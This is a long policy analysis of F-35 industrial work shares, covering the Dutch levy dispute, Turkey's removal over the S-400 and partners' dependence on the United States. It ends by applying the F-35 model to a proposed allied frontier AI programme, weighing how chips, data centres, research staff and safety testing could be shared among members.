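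Two countries are too few to prove a general rule, and India's slow procurement system may explain its disappointments just as well as its weak factories do. Germany got its leverage from juste retour in a joint programme, not from an offset. It could already design aircraft when it joined, which fits Spindel's view that advanced work goes to countries with advanced industries.

### The Dutch sum

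The F-35 partners joined with high expectations. In June 2003 a study for the Pentagon by the consultants First Equity predicted that work on the aircraft might do more than anything else for the finances of many aerospace companies for decades. It also warned that firms outside the programme might lose their combat aircraft business, Trimble reported in FlightGlobal. The Pentagon wanted partners to stay, and a firm's sales are not the same as a return to its country. If the warning had been right, the case for joining would have been stronger, because firms outside the programme would have had less other work. But the Typhoon, the French Rafale and the Swedish Gripen all found more buyers.

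The Dutch government did a more careful calculation. It decided in 2002 that joining the F-35's development should cost taxpayers no more than waiting and buying the finished aircraft off the shelf. The Tweede Kamer's *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16* (2005), a letter from three ministers, gives the figures. They are present values, which count money due in the future at less than its face value:

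| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Contribution to development ($800 million) | −663 |
| Development charge avoided | +171 |
| Share of levies on exported aircraft | +115 |
| American administration charge avoided | +148 |
| Gap | −229 |

The Dutch were exempt from the development charge that a later buyer might have to pay. They would also avoid the charge for buying through the US government, which they put at 5%. The programme then expected to export 1,390 aircraft to buyers outside the partnership.

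These savings depended on the government's assumption that a later buyer had a 50% chance of being excused the development charge. If all later buyers had to pay it, the saving would roughly double and the gap would fall to about €60 million. If none did, the gap would be about €400 million.

The calculation left out the work that Dutch firms would win. The government treated that work as a benefit to the firms and asked them to pay for it. They agreed to pay 3.5% of their turnover from F-35 production, which the government expected to raise €191 million. The economics ministry provisionally added €42 million, which left a surplus of €4 million.

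The levy was fair, because the industry could afford to cover the cost of getting the contracts if they were as valuable as it claimed. According to a later Tweede Kamer paper, the economics minister said in 2010 that she knew of no other partner that charged its firms this way. She added that the programme's main contractors did not let suppliers build the levy into their prices, so the suppliers had to pay it out of their profits.

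### The dispute over the levy

The agreement required a new calculation in 2008, and the numbers had begun to move long before then:

| Date | Amount for industry to cover (€ million) | Levy rate | Implied turnover (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 agreement | 191 | 3.5% | 5.5 |
| January 2005 estimate | 267 | 6.74% | 4.0 |
| 2008 recalculation | 302 | 10.1% | 3.0 |
| 2009 arbitration | 157 | 4.49% | 3.5 |
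| 2010 settlement | 105 | about 3% on average | 3.5 |

The last column divides the amount to be covered by the levy rate to give the present value of the turnover on which firms would pay. That turnover's present value fell by almost half between 2002 and 2008, which raised the levy rate more than the growth in the amount to be covered did.

The weak dollar was the main reason joining looked worse for the Netherlands in 2005. The Dutch had bought the dollars for their contribution in advance at about €1.06 each, but by January 2005 a dollar was worth €0.76. The contribution's cost was therefore fixed, while the savings, the export levies and the firms' future sales all shrank in euros. The F-35's rising cost made joining look better, because partners did not have to pay the extra development costs and later buyers might.

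A levy of 10.1% of turnover could have wiped out many suppliers' profits. In December 2008 the aerospace industry went to arbitration and asked for a rate of zero. The arbitrators decided that the 2002 agreement did not allow the state to use the price it had paid for dollars before July 2008. The state had to use an average market rate of about €0.82 per dollar instead, which cut the gap by €145 million, according to the 2009 Tweede Kamer letter. The state had already paid the higher price, so taxpayers bore a loss that the government had meant to recover from the firms.

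The minister replied that the sum had always left out some benefits of joining. She said the Netherlands saved €100 million on a conventional offset and, by sharing the programme's operational tests, could avoid about €200 million in extra costs for a national test programme. She put the present value of the two at about €150 million. Adding that to the state's calculation would have reduced the gap from €302 million to about €152 million, close to the arbitrators' figure. But the parties had deliberately left such items out of the sum. The tests also cost money, because the Netherlands later had to pay to store its test aircraft.

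Even after winning, the government did not make the firms pay the full €157 million. It worried that a rate of 4.49% would cost them orders, so it offered to accept €105 million and took the other €52 million from the budgets of the defence and economics ministries. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2010), a written exchange with the opposition MP Van Dijk, the minister, Van der Hoeven, maintained that this had no consequences for taxpayers, because the ministries would spend less on aviation and industry. That is a generous reading, since taxpayers lost whatever the money would have bought. According to the Tweede Kamer record, another MP had reminded parliament in April 2010 that Prime Minister Wim Kok had promised in 2002 that joining would not cost taxpayers a cent more than buying a finished jet.

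Under the settlement, the rate was to start at 2% and rise to 4.1% by 2020, but in late 2014 the firms objected that the increases would make them uncompetitive. In 2015 the government agreed to keep the rate at 2%, apply it to more kinds of maintenance work and extend the payments by ten years, to 2062, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Remittances paid to the Dutch state by Dutch aerospace companies*.

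The original calculation was also based on the Netherlands buying 85 aircraft, but in 2013 it decided on 37. The charges it avoided depended on how many aircraft it bought. On the 2002 assumptions, an order for 37 would have reduced those savings from €319 million to about €139 million and widened the gap to around €410 million. Later orders have narrowed the gap again.

The firms' resistance gives some idea of what the work was worth to them. They were willing to give up about €105 million over half a century, and said that paying faster would lose them business. They had a strong incentive to understate what they could pay, and the figure excludes any gain to their workers. But even several times that amount would be far too little to compensate a country for abandoning a fighter programme worth billions. The Netherlands had no such programme to abandon, and it still had trouble recovering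 the much smaller cost of joining through the work.

### Forecasts and orders

In February 2002, Lockheed Martin forecast that Dutch firms would earn $8 billion from F-35 production. The Dutch parliament wanted evidence, and getting it took most of 2004. Lockheed Martin sent a letter in September, withdrew it because it did not answer all the government's questions, and sent another in December after Dutch officials visited the company.

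The second letter, which the Tweede Kamer paper summarises, divided the production work into contracts that Dutch firms had a good chance of winning and more speculative ones. About $2.3 billion would follow from development contracts the firms already held. Another $4.9 billion depended on contracts still under negotiation, some of them with foreign competitors, and a further $2 billion to $4 billion on work the programme had not yet planned in detail. Lockheed Martin also assumed it would build 6,000 aircraft, although the Dutch calculation used 4,500. The ministers asked Dutch industry whether the forecast was realistic. Industry thought it was, and the ministers left it unchanged.

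The letter gave a separate estimate of $800 million for development and early production. Dutch firms had reached that total by the end of 2009, with orders worth $806 million, but $335 million of those orders were provisional. Only $91 million of the firm orders were for production, the work on which companies paid the levy. By September 2010 the state had collected less than €500,000.

The Government of the Netherlands' undated web page *Orders in the F-35 programme (JSF)* puts the total at more than €1 billion, shared among over 90 companies and institutions. It is too early to say that the forecast has failed, because production will continue for years and maintenance for decades. But the programme now plans only about 3,600 aircraft, and the ministers' tables from 2005 implied that a cut from 4,500 to 3,500 would cost Dutch firms €1.6 billion in turnover.

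British firms did much better early on than those of the other partners. GAO counted $14 billion of development subcontracts by the end of 2003, and British companies had won 24.2% of that, or about $3.4 billion. This was already more than the $2.1 billion their government had promised to pay. The other seven partners had together promised almost $2.5 billion, and their firms had won about $230 million, or nine cents for each dollar promised. GAO's count covered only the top layer of suppliers and part of the next, and it came before most production work. But the shortfall explains why several governments were complaining at the time.

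Australia was one of those seven. Its ministers have more recently claimed that Australian firms have won over A$4 billion of F-35 contracts, many times the $144 million Australia contributed to development. Like Britain's £22 billion, that figure is total sales, and it includes support work as well as production.

Norway had also complained about its return, but it stayed in the programme in 2006 after Lockheed Martin offered more work, which might be worth up to NKr20 billion. Espen Barth Eide, then assistant defence minister, told Warwick that NKr12 billion of it was "quite certain if we stay on board". Because the work depended on staying, it gave Norway a reason to keep its place in the programme and, later, to buy the aircraft.

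### Why governments still want the work

A work share benefits a few places, while millions of taxpayers share the cost. People in a town with an F-35 factory know what they would lose if the government bought another aircraft, and their representatives will say so. Kapstein argues in a draft paper, *Capturing Fortress Europe* (2005), that the programme's designers counted on this. Europe was building three fighters in the 1990s, and American officials feared that its governments would stop buying American ones. Giving European firms a share of the F-35 work created local lobbies for the aircraft. If he is right, the work shares were partly a sales cost for Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon, and may have been good value for them even where they were poor value for the buyer.

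Local work also makes an expensive foreign purchase easier to defend politically. Army Technology notes that offsets can deflect domestic criticism of choosing a foreign supplier. Publicity from a factory opening can help a government at the next election, even if ministers know the factory will bring few additional jobs.

Security of supply is a better reason for seeking the work. A country that can overhaul its own engines is less likely to have its fighters grounded by a strike, a war or a shortage elsewhere. This benefit is hard to price, so the net-gain formula tends to leave it out. Only some kinds of work provide it, such as a repair depot that can keep the national fleet flying. A country with a factory that makes one door for every F-35 still needs all the other parts from abroad.

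The political appeal of offsets sometimes does damage. In 1999 South Africa agreed to buy warships, submarines and aircraft for R29.9 billion, and the government defended the deal by promising offsets worth several times as much and some 65,000 jobs. Ministers asked for a comparison of training jets that left out price, and they chose the British Hawk over a cheaper Italian aircraft partly because of its offsets. In 2005 a court convicted Schabir Shaik, financial adviser to the later president Jacob Zuma, of corruption that included seeking a bribe for Zuma from a French company with a contract in the deal. Zuma has denied wrongdoing. The bribe was not for an offset project, but large, unverifiable promises of local investment had made it harder for the public to judge whether the government was buying the right weapons at a fair price.

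## What happens when access or work is withdrawn

F-35 work brings in income over decades, so a country that leaves the programme early loses most of that income and may lose the aircraft as well. So far this has happened to one partner, Turkey. Since 2025 several other governments have wondered whether it could happen to them.

### What each side controls

The United States controls most of what keeps an F-35 useful after delivery. Lockheed Martin writes the software, and the programme office decides which upgrades come first. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which its sensors use to recognise particular radars and missiles. Laboratories at an air base in Florida update these files as other countries change their equipment. Even the laboratories that partner countries share, one for Britain and Australia and another for Norway and Italy, are at that base.

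The F-35's logistics system, ALIS, handles maintenance records, parts orders and mission planning, and connects to servers in the United States. A newer system, ODIN, is replacing it. Programme officials have said that an F-35 can fly for about 30 days without connecting to ALIS. Some partners disliked how much the Americans could learn about their flying from ALIS, and had Lockheed Martin develop a filter for the data.

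Spare parts come largely from a shared pool that the US government owns, and the pool runs short even in normal times. According to GAO's May 2020 report *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, F-35s in service were not meeting the armed forces' requirements, mainly for lack of spares.

The partners have some control too. The British firm Martin-Baker makes every F-35's ejection seat, and BAE Systems builds every rear fuselage. Small parts can also hold up deliveries. In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a month because a magnet in one pump contained a Chinese alloy. Britain could therefore halt production, but it would also halt deliveries to its own air force and leave its factories without work.

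### Is there a kill switch?

In March 2025, when Washington briefly stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence, a rumour spread that the United States could disable F-35s remotely. The F-35 programme office denied that a remote kill switch existed, and nobody has shown publicly that the United States has this ability.

Dnes.bg's *Как Америка може да „изключи“ датските F-35 в сблъсък за Гренландия*, a Bulgarian news article, reports arguments for worrying about a kill switch anyway. Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German firm Hensoldt, said that the switch was more than a rumour, but that it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through its mission planning system. Hensoldt makes radars for the rival Typhoon, so he was not a neutral source. The American analyst Richard Aboulafia acknowledged that no one had confirmed a switch, but thought that if a little code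 could disable the aircraft, one should assume the code exists. A defence ministry can reasonably plan on that assumption, but it isn't evidence that there is a switch.

Washington wouldn't need a switch, because it could stop sending parts, software and mission data, and the fleet would become less useful week by week. Justin Bronk, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, pointed out that most European forces also depend on the United States for communications, electronic warfare support and fresh munitions in any serious conflict. A European air force with a different fighter would still have those problems.

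### Britain's threat to walk away

Britain raised the question of control before it had committed to buying the aircraft. It wanted what it called "operational sovereignty", the ability to operate, maintain and upgrade its F-35s without asking permission each time. American export rules stood in the way. The Bush administration had promised to exempt Britain from many of them, but leading members of the House of Representatives refused, and by late 2005 the administration had given up. Early in 2006 the Pentagon also proposed cancelling a second engine for the F-35, in which Rolls-Royce had a 40% share.

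In March 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not be able to buy the F-35 without the technology it needed. In May, President Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would get operational sovereignty. The House of Commons defence committee was not reassured, and told the ministry to prepare an alternative in case the details were not settled by the end of the year. Drayson signed the production agreement that December, after receiving further assurances.

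It's not clear how much Britain won. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international side, said the United States would not give the aircraft's source code to any partner, including Britain. But Dnes.bg reports that Britain and Israel are the only foreign users with enough access to the code to operate with much autonomy. Israel's aircraft do carry some Israeli electronics and software. Britain's independence seems to rest more on facilities at home and promises of cooperation than on control over the code.

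But Britain did get more than it had been offered in 2005. It was the largest foreign partner, was considering an order for up to 150 aircraft, and had not yet signed.

### Turkey and the S-400

Turkey had promised $175 million for development and planned to buy 100 aircraft. In May 2014 it authorised an order for the first two, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s*.

Turkey also wanted long-range air defence missiles. In 2015 it dropped a plan to buy them from China. It complained that Western sellers would not offer acceptable terms, and in 2017 it agreed to buy the Russian S-400 system for an estimated $2.5 billion. The Pentagon objected that operating the S-400 alongside the F-35 could let Russia learn about the aircraft's capabilities. Turkey disputed this and proposed a joint technical group to study the risk, but Washington refused. In December 2018 Washington approved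 a possible sale of American Patriot missiles for $3.5 billion, but Turkey went ahead with the Russian purchase.

Turkey formally took delivery of its first F-35 from Lockheed Martin in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training. The first S-400 equipment reached Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme. That December, Congress banned the transfer of F-35s to Turkey. A year later, the United States imposed sanctions that restricted export licences and loans for the Turkish arms procurement agency.

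The Pentagon estimated that Turkish firms would lose more than $9 billion in contracts over the life of the programme. That figure is sales, not net gain, but it was still one of the largest amounts of industrial work any F-35 partner stood to lose. Turkey took delivery of the missiles even though it had known about the threat to this work for at least a year.

### Replacing 1,005 parts

Turkish companies supplied 1,005 parts for the airframe and engine, and were the only source of some of them. One firm, Ayesaş, was the sole supplier of the large cockpit display. If making parts gives a country power over the programme, Turkey's case should have shown it.

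The Pentagon told the programme to find other suppliers and to stop placing orders in Turkey after March 2020. By December 2019, five months after Turkey's removal, the programme had identified a new source for every part, but about 15 parts still needed work to reach the production rate. According to Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule* (2020), roughly a tenth of the replacement suppliers were new to the F-35 and needed time to get up to speed. To avoid delays and extra cost, the programme therefore kept accepting Turkish parts for aircraft due for delivery as late as 2022, about three years after the removal.

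The number of parts reaching Lockheed Martin late had already risen from under 2,000 in August 2017 to more than 10,000 in July 2019, and GAO expected Turkey's removal to make shortages worse. The harm is hard to see in the delivery record. The next year's edition of GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* found that Lockheed Martin had delivered 94 aircraft by November 2020, 65 of them late. Officials blamed faulty fasteners, damaged fuel tank equipment, parts shortages and the pandemic. They did not name the search for new suppliers to replace the Turkish ones as a cause, though it remained on GAO's list of production risks.

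In July 2019 Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, expected the United States to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work out of Turkey. *GAO*, an article by the Turkish defence website TurDef about the 2021 report, puts the cost of removing Turkey at $108 million. The two figures may not cover the same things. The programme had just negotiated a price of $73 million for an F-35A, so even $600 million would have bought only about eight aircraft. It was also a small sum compared with the nearly $400 billion the programme expected to spend on development and procurement.

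### Turkey's money and the talks on its return

Turkey has paid about $1.4 billion for F-35s, according to Turkish media reports relayed by SigmaLive's *Συνομιλίες Άγκυρας-Ουάσιγκτον για έξι F-35 της Τουρκίας*. Six finished aircraft are in storage in the United States. In 2020 the US Air Force arranged to buy eight others that Lockheed Martin had been building for Turkey. In 2021 President Erdoğan suggested putting Turkey's money towards American F-16s, but the two governments have not announced a settlement. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 Typhoons from Britain.

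Erdoğan raised the F-35 again with President Trump in September 2025. On 1 December 2026, after talks between the two defence ministers, Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and that "we're going to get Turkey the F-35s". The Turkish defence ministry was more cautious two days later, saying that contacts would continue, according to Enikos' *Τουρκία*.

American law requires more than a president's announcement to end the ban. The secretaries of defence and state must certify to Congress that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400s or anything associated with them, that it has given credible assurances not to acquire them again, and that since July 2019 it has bought no other Russian equipment that could endanger the F-35. The ban can end only 90 days after they certify this. Even if they had done so on the day Trump spoke, it could not have ended before March 2027.

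Turkey also has to find somewhere to send the missiles. It has been discussing a transfer to the United Arab Emirates since July, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Proto Thema's *Ο Ερντογάν βιάζεται να κλείσει το «deal» με τον Τραμπ*. Another idea was to station them in Saudi Arabia under Turkish control, but that would probably fail the legal test because Turkey would still possess them. Russia says any transfer needs its approval. According to The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026), Israel opposes the sale, and Congress, which the Democrats will control from 3 January, would have to act to lift the other sanctions.

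The two sides may want different deals. Turkey's defence minister wants the original 100 aircraft on the original terms, though Bianet reports that Turkey is seeking at least 40. Erdoğan's coalition ally Devlet Bahçeli wants full technical control of the aircraft, with no American say over their targets. That is more control than Britain seems to have obtained.

Getting the work back would be harder still for Turkey, because it would take a separate agreement. Other companies now make the parts that Turkey used to make, and their governments would object to handing back the contracts. By contrast, Washington could release the six stored aircraft without taking anything from another partner.

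### Dutch parts for Israeli jets

The Netherlands has tested, more or less by accident, whether a partner can withhold F-35 parts from another country. Woensdrecht has one of three regional warehouses for American-owned F-35 parts, and Israel was among the countries it supplied. In December 2023 three Dutch rights groups asked a court in The Hague to stop the shipments to Israel because of the war in Gaza.

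The state's lawyer, Reimer Veldhuis, argued that a ban would be pointless because "the United States would deliver these parts to Israel from another place", according to TRT World's *Dutch court rejects bid to halt transfer of F-35 jet parts*. The court rejected the groups' request. In February 2024 an appeals court reversed that decision because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of international law. The government stopped the direct exports and appealed.

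The ban left a large gap. Dutch firms also make parts for new aircraft and for the programme's shared stock, and some of these could reach Israel through the United States. The rights groups went back to court over this, but in July 2024 a judge ruled that the government was already complying with the appeals court's order.

On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeals judges had gone too far. The minister, not the courts, had to assess the risk, and the government had six weeks to do so, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license*. Within hours, the government said that resuming the exports would be unreasonable in the circumstances, according to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling*. It thus chose to keep a ban that it had fought in court for more than a year and a half, and it does not appear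 to have lifted the ban since.

Israel's F-35s were still flying sixteen months after the ban began, when they bombed Iran in June 2025. This fits Veldhuis's prediction that Washington would send parts by another route. No public record shows which parts were rerouted, though, and Israel may also have had its own stocks.

Britain potentially had more power over the same aircraft than the Dutch but chose not to use it. In September 2024 it suspended some arms export licences for Israel but let British firms keep supplying F-35 parts to the shared pool. Ministers said they could not keep those parts from Israel without disrupting supply to every other F-35 user. In June 2025 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to this decision. The Americans could replace the delivery route through the Dutch warehouse more easily than they could replace British parts, but withholding those parts would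 have hurt the whole alliance.

Germany was able to hold up Typhoon sales to Saudi Arabia because no one else supplied the aircraft's German parts and Britain could not overrule the German government. By contrast, an F-35 supplier shares its customers with the United States, which also owns the stock of parts.

### Canada, Switzerland and Denmark

Canada began reviewing its order for 88 F-35s in March 2025, early in Trump's trade war against it. The review was still under way when the first two aircraft reached a training base in Arizona in October 2026. Canada has committed to pay for only 16, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). Cost is an issue as well as trust in the United States. The expected purchase price has risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion, and weapons and buildings bring the total to C$33.2 billion, according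 to El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026).

The Swedish company Saab is offering Canada its Gripen E, either in place of the F-35 or alongside a smaller F-35 fleet. It would build or assemble the aircraft in Canada if Canada ordered at least 40. El Español's *Saab se alía con la industria canadiense* (2026) reports that Saab has signed agreements with three Canadian companies and promises up to 12,600 direct and indirect jobs. The jobs figure is Saab's own forecast, but Lockheed Martin can't easily match the promise under the best value rule. One of the three companies, Magellan Aerospace, already makes F-35 tail parts, so it may have work whichever aircraft Canada buys.

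The Gripen would reduce Canada's dependence on the United States but not end it, because the aircraft's engine is American and needs American export permission. Washington has also warned that choosing the Gripen could affect the two countries' joint air defence command, NORAD. A mixed fleet would need separate training, maintenance and spares for each type of aircraft.

Switzerland's dispute with Washington is about price. The Swiss government told the public that it had a fixed price of about 6 billion francs for 36 aircraft, but Washington said there had been a misunderstanding. A Swiss parliamentary committee has since concluded that the fixed price never existed (Larson, 2026, *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*). Keeping all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion francs. The government intends to ask for 394 million instead and buy about 30. Including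 weapons and support, the cost per aircraft would rise from about 168 million francs to 214 million.

Switzerland was also waiting for American Patriot missiles, which will arrive four to five years late because Washington put Ukraine first. Bloomberg's *Swiss Reduce F-35 Order to 30, Mull European Air Defense System* (2026) reported that the Swiss government now wants a second air defence system, preferably European-made, to depend less on one country. Switzerland is still buying the F-35, and Swissinfo's *F-35 jets* (2026) reported that the findings on the fixed price would have no immediate consequences.

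Denmark had the most reason to worry, because the United States, which supplies its fighters, wanted to take over Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, because Washington could ground the aircraft by withholding spare parts. In January 2026 Denmark completed its switch from the F-16 to an all-F-35 fighter fleet, and later that year it finalised an order for 16 more (Aviation Week, *Denmark Finalizes 2nd F-35 Order Despite Production Fire, Trump Threats*). In November its parliament unanimously ratified a security agreement with the United States on Greenland, hoping to end the standoff (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*).

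Denmark had reasons to buy more F-35s from a government it fears. It also fears Russia, it already has the bases and trained crews for them, and another fighter would have taken years to arrive.

### New orders and a closed successor

Doubts about the United States have not yet reduced orders for the F-35 by much. Israel flies 48 and has another 52 on order, and Saudi Arabia may become a customer.

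The ten-year framework proposed in October 2026 suggests that the Americans are counting on foreign buyers. At the planned rate, ten years of production would yield 1,560 aircraft, of which the United States would take 850. Foreign air forces would have to buy the other 710 or so, and could join the bulk purchasing that is supposed to lower the price, according to Airforce Technology. Lockheed Martin would put $7 billion of its own money into supporting the programme, according to Daily Sabah. But Congress still has to approve and fund the plan, and the framework doesn't commit any foreign government to anything.

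The buyers have some power as a group, because fewer foreign orders would make America's own F-35s more expensive too. But one country cutting six aircraft, as Switzerland is doing, will hardly worry the Pentagon.

FlightGlobal reports that the United States has closed the F-47, its next fighter, to foreign partners because it wants to move faster, protect sensitive technology and avoid the compromises of joint development. When Trump announced the aircraft in March 2025, he said that versions for allies might be about 10% less capable, because "someday, maybe they're not our allies". An F-35 partner that has put up with American control in the hope of joining the next programme has so far not gained a place in it.

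### What protected a government

Being the only source of a part protected Turkish companies for a while, but it did not keep Turkey in the programme. A large stock of spares would have been more useful to an air force. The United States stopped supporting Iran's 79 American-made F-14s after the 1979 revolution, but Iran flew them throughout its eight-year war with Iraq and for decades afterwards by stripping some aircraft to repair others and by making or smuggling in parts. An F-35 would probably become less effective sooner, because it also needs new software and mission data. Most F-35 operators also draw their spares from a shared pool, so they have little to stockpile.

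Contract terms protected Turkey even less. Turkey argued that the partnership agreement gave the United States no right to expel it. The other partners signed a new agreement without Turkey, and in April 2021 the United States formally notified it that it was out. Turkey had hired an American law firm a few months earlier to help it get back in. More than five years later, it has neither the aircraft nor a refund.

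Governments that had not yet committed their money did better. Britain won its assurances before it signed, and Canada can still turn down 72 aircraft, which is why Saab is trying to sell it fighters. Switzerland limited its extra costs by ordering fewer aircraft. A government loses some of this protection with each contract it signs, and Denmark, which no longer has any other fighter, has little left.

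## What a frontier AI programme could share out

The United States would probably lead a shared AI programme, as it leads the F-35. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed the F-35, also called the Joint Strike Fighter, as a model for such a programme. Belfield considered it a more relevant analogy than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which advocates of joint AI projects cite more often. At CERN, governments pool money for machines that none could easily afford alone, and rival states can take part because its basic research has little military use. Frontier AI has clear military uses and spies could steal a model, so Belfield thought a joint project with China was neither feasible nor desirable.

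### An F-35 for AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading Western technology companies. The allies might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU or NATO countries, such as the Netherlands and France. They would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster of them and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. As with the F-35, one lead contractor could work with subcontractors from several member countries.

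He gives Washington three reasons to include its allies. They could share the cost. They have things the project needs, such as Dutch and Taiwanese chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. And having several governments in the project would make it harder to cut corners on safety or plan a surprise attack in secret, which might reassure China.

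Belfield says the F-35's three tiers reflect how much each country paid, its access to technology and subcontracts, and its place in the queue for aircraft, though in fact firms from countries in every tier could bid for subcontracts. He does not assign countries to tiers in the AI project, but expects the United States to have the first and fullest access, as it does with the F-35.

Research and development for the F-35 cost about $70 billion, not $400 billion as Belfield says. His figure matches later estimates of the total acquisition cost, which includes buying the American aircraft. He compares it with the cost of building and running a data centre for a training run of 10^29 operations, some 5,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, which he also puts at about $400 billion. That is nearly six times the cost of developing the fighter.

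This gives governments more reason to share the bill, but the F-35 is no precedent for sharing one that large. Its foreign partners promised $4.5 billion, or 13.7% of the development cost. The same share of a $400 billion project would be about $55 billion.

Washington may not need the allies' money anyway. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion for 2026 alone. That covers many sites, but Belfield thought in 2024 that a single project costing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company". The allies' chip technology now looks like a better reason to include them than their money.

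Belfield compares the allied project with one run by private companies and one run by a single government. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding rivalry, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

One objection is that the allies would pay without deciding anything, because he expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them. He replies that allies could negotiate terms before joining, could always leave, and might even threaten to build a rival project. He admits that this threat is weak for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which rely on the United States for protection. The same dependence made Japan give way over the FS-X.

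American officials might also worry about spies. Belfield's answer is to put the clusters in the United States, with the American security services in charge of protecting them. That may well be necessary, but it would rule out giving the allies the largest construction contracts.

Belfield's plan also goes further than the F-35 agreements in discouraging rivals. If the project succeeded, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to it first, and perhaps only to it for a time. Other developers could still train smaller models, build on the project's models or buy its older chips. Belfield says this would not ban private frontier training, but the effect might be the same for a developer who can't buy the most advanced chips.

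### Eight components and who could supply them

An AI programme has fewer separable parts than a fighter, and a handful of countries already supply the most valuable ones.

| Component | Likely suppliers | What the supplier earns | Can countries divide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Sales and servicing of machines | Barely, because few companies can make it |
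| Chips and memory | United States (design), Taiwan, South Korea | Chip sales | Only slowly, by building new factories |
| Power and data centres | Countries with spare electricity and quick permits | Construction work, electricity sales, taxes | Yes for running models, less easily for training them |
| Research staff | United States, Britain, Canada and others | Salaries and expertise | Yes, though people move |
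| Data | Any country | Licence fees | Yes |
| Safety testing | Government AI safety institutes | Budgets and early knowledge of new models | Yes |
| Local adaptation | Firms in any member country | Fees from local customers | Yes |
| Model ownership | The developer or a joint organisation | Profits and control | Profits yes, control only through voting or vetoes |

The chip industry is concentrated. Belfield notes that the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

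These firms are already earning the money. A promise to buy ASML's machines would do little to compensate the Netherlands, because American chip companies need them with or without an AI agreement. A country with nothing comparable would need a new factory, which would be slow and expensive to build. Belfield thought it unclear how far even America's large subsidies would bring chip production home. The chip industry therefore has the most valuable work, but a programme could give little of it to newcomers.

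Data centres are much easier to place, but most of the money spent on them leaves the host country. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors cite Bank of America research that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost. For a $5 billion data centre, about $4 billion goes on equipment, mainly chips designed by American companies. The rest covers construction, cooling and electrical systems, and some of those parts are imported too.

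Supplying electricity to a data centre brings in only a small share of the revenue the centre generates. The same study estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre running at full capacity brings in nearly $200 million a month, or almost $2.4 billion a year. In its American baseline, electricity accounts for less than 5% of revenue, so the power supplier would receive under $120 million a year. The host government can tax the operator's profits only if the operator books them in that country.

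Training a model is harder to split between countries than running one. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, which takes longer over distance. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate locations. A finished model can run in any country that has the chips. A programme could therefore give many members a data centre for serving their own users, but would probably keep its largest training runs in one or two places.

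Research jobs may be hard to share out in practice. A laboratory with military-grade security might accept only vetted citizens, make them work in windowless rooms and restrict their travel. A partner could also lose its best researchers to an American site. Those who returned would know how to train a frontier model, which is the knowledge their country would need to start its own project. South Korea's fighter posed the same problem, but AI researchers can take home much more of the important knowledge in their heads.

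A country can sell access to health records, scientific data or text in its own language, but its bargaining power falls once the developer has a copy, unless the country can keep providing new material.

Safety testing suits a group of countries better, and several already have institutes for it. Japan might test for one kind of danger and Canada for another, and both would learn about new models before release. The budgets would be small compared with those for chips, and the testers might need access to the model weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also notes that Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A government that contributed testing would therefore gain knowledge and some influence, but no guarantee that the shared model was safe.

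Local adaptation means training a finished model further for a particular language, profession or public service. Belfield suggests sending model weights to each member country, where licensed companies or agencies could adapt them and sell access to local users. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities. Adaptation would create real businesses, but like F-35 repair depots, they would depend on somebody else's design.

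### Resources, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the benefits that a leading state or company could share into three groups. The first is the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and expertise. The second is access to finished systems. The third is the proceeds, which could be shared through cash transfers, tax revenue or company shares.

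The report is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, including to poorer countries, but the distinction is useful here. A country that has promised not to develop frontier AI could use shared chips and training methods to break its promise. Access and money carry less of this risk, but they are less attractive to a government that wants technological independence, because it would still be using somebody else's model.

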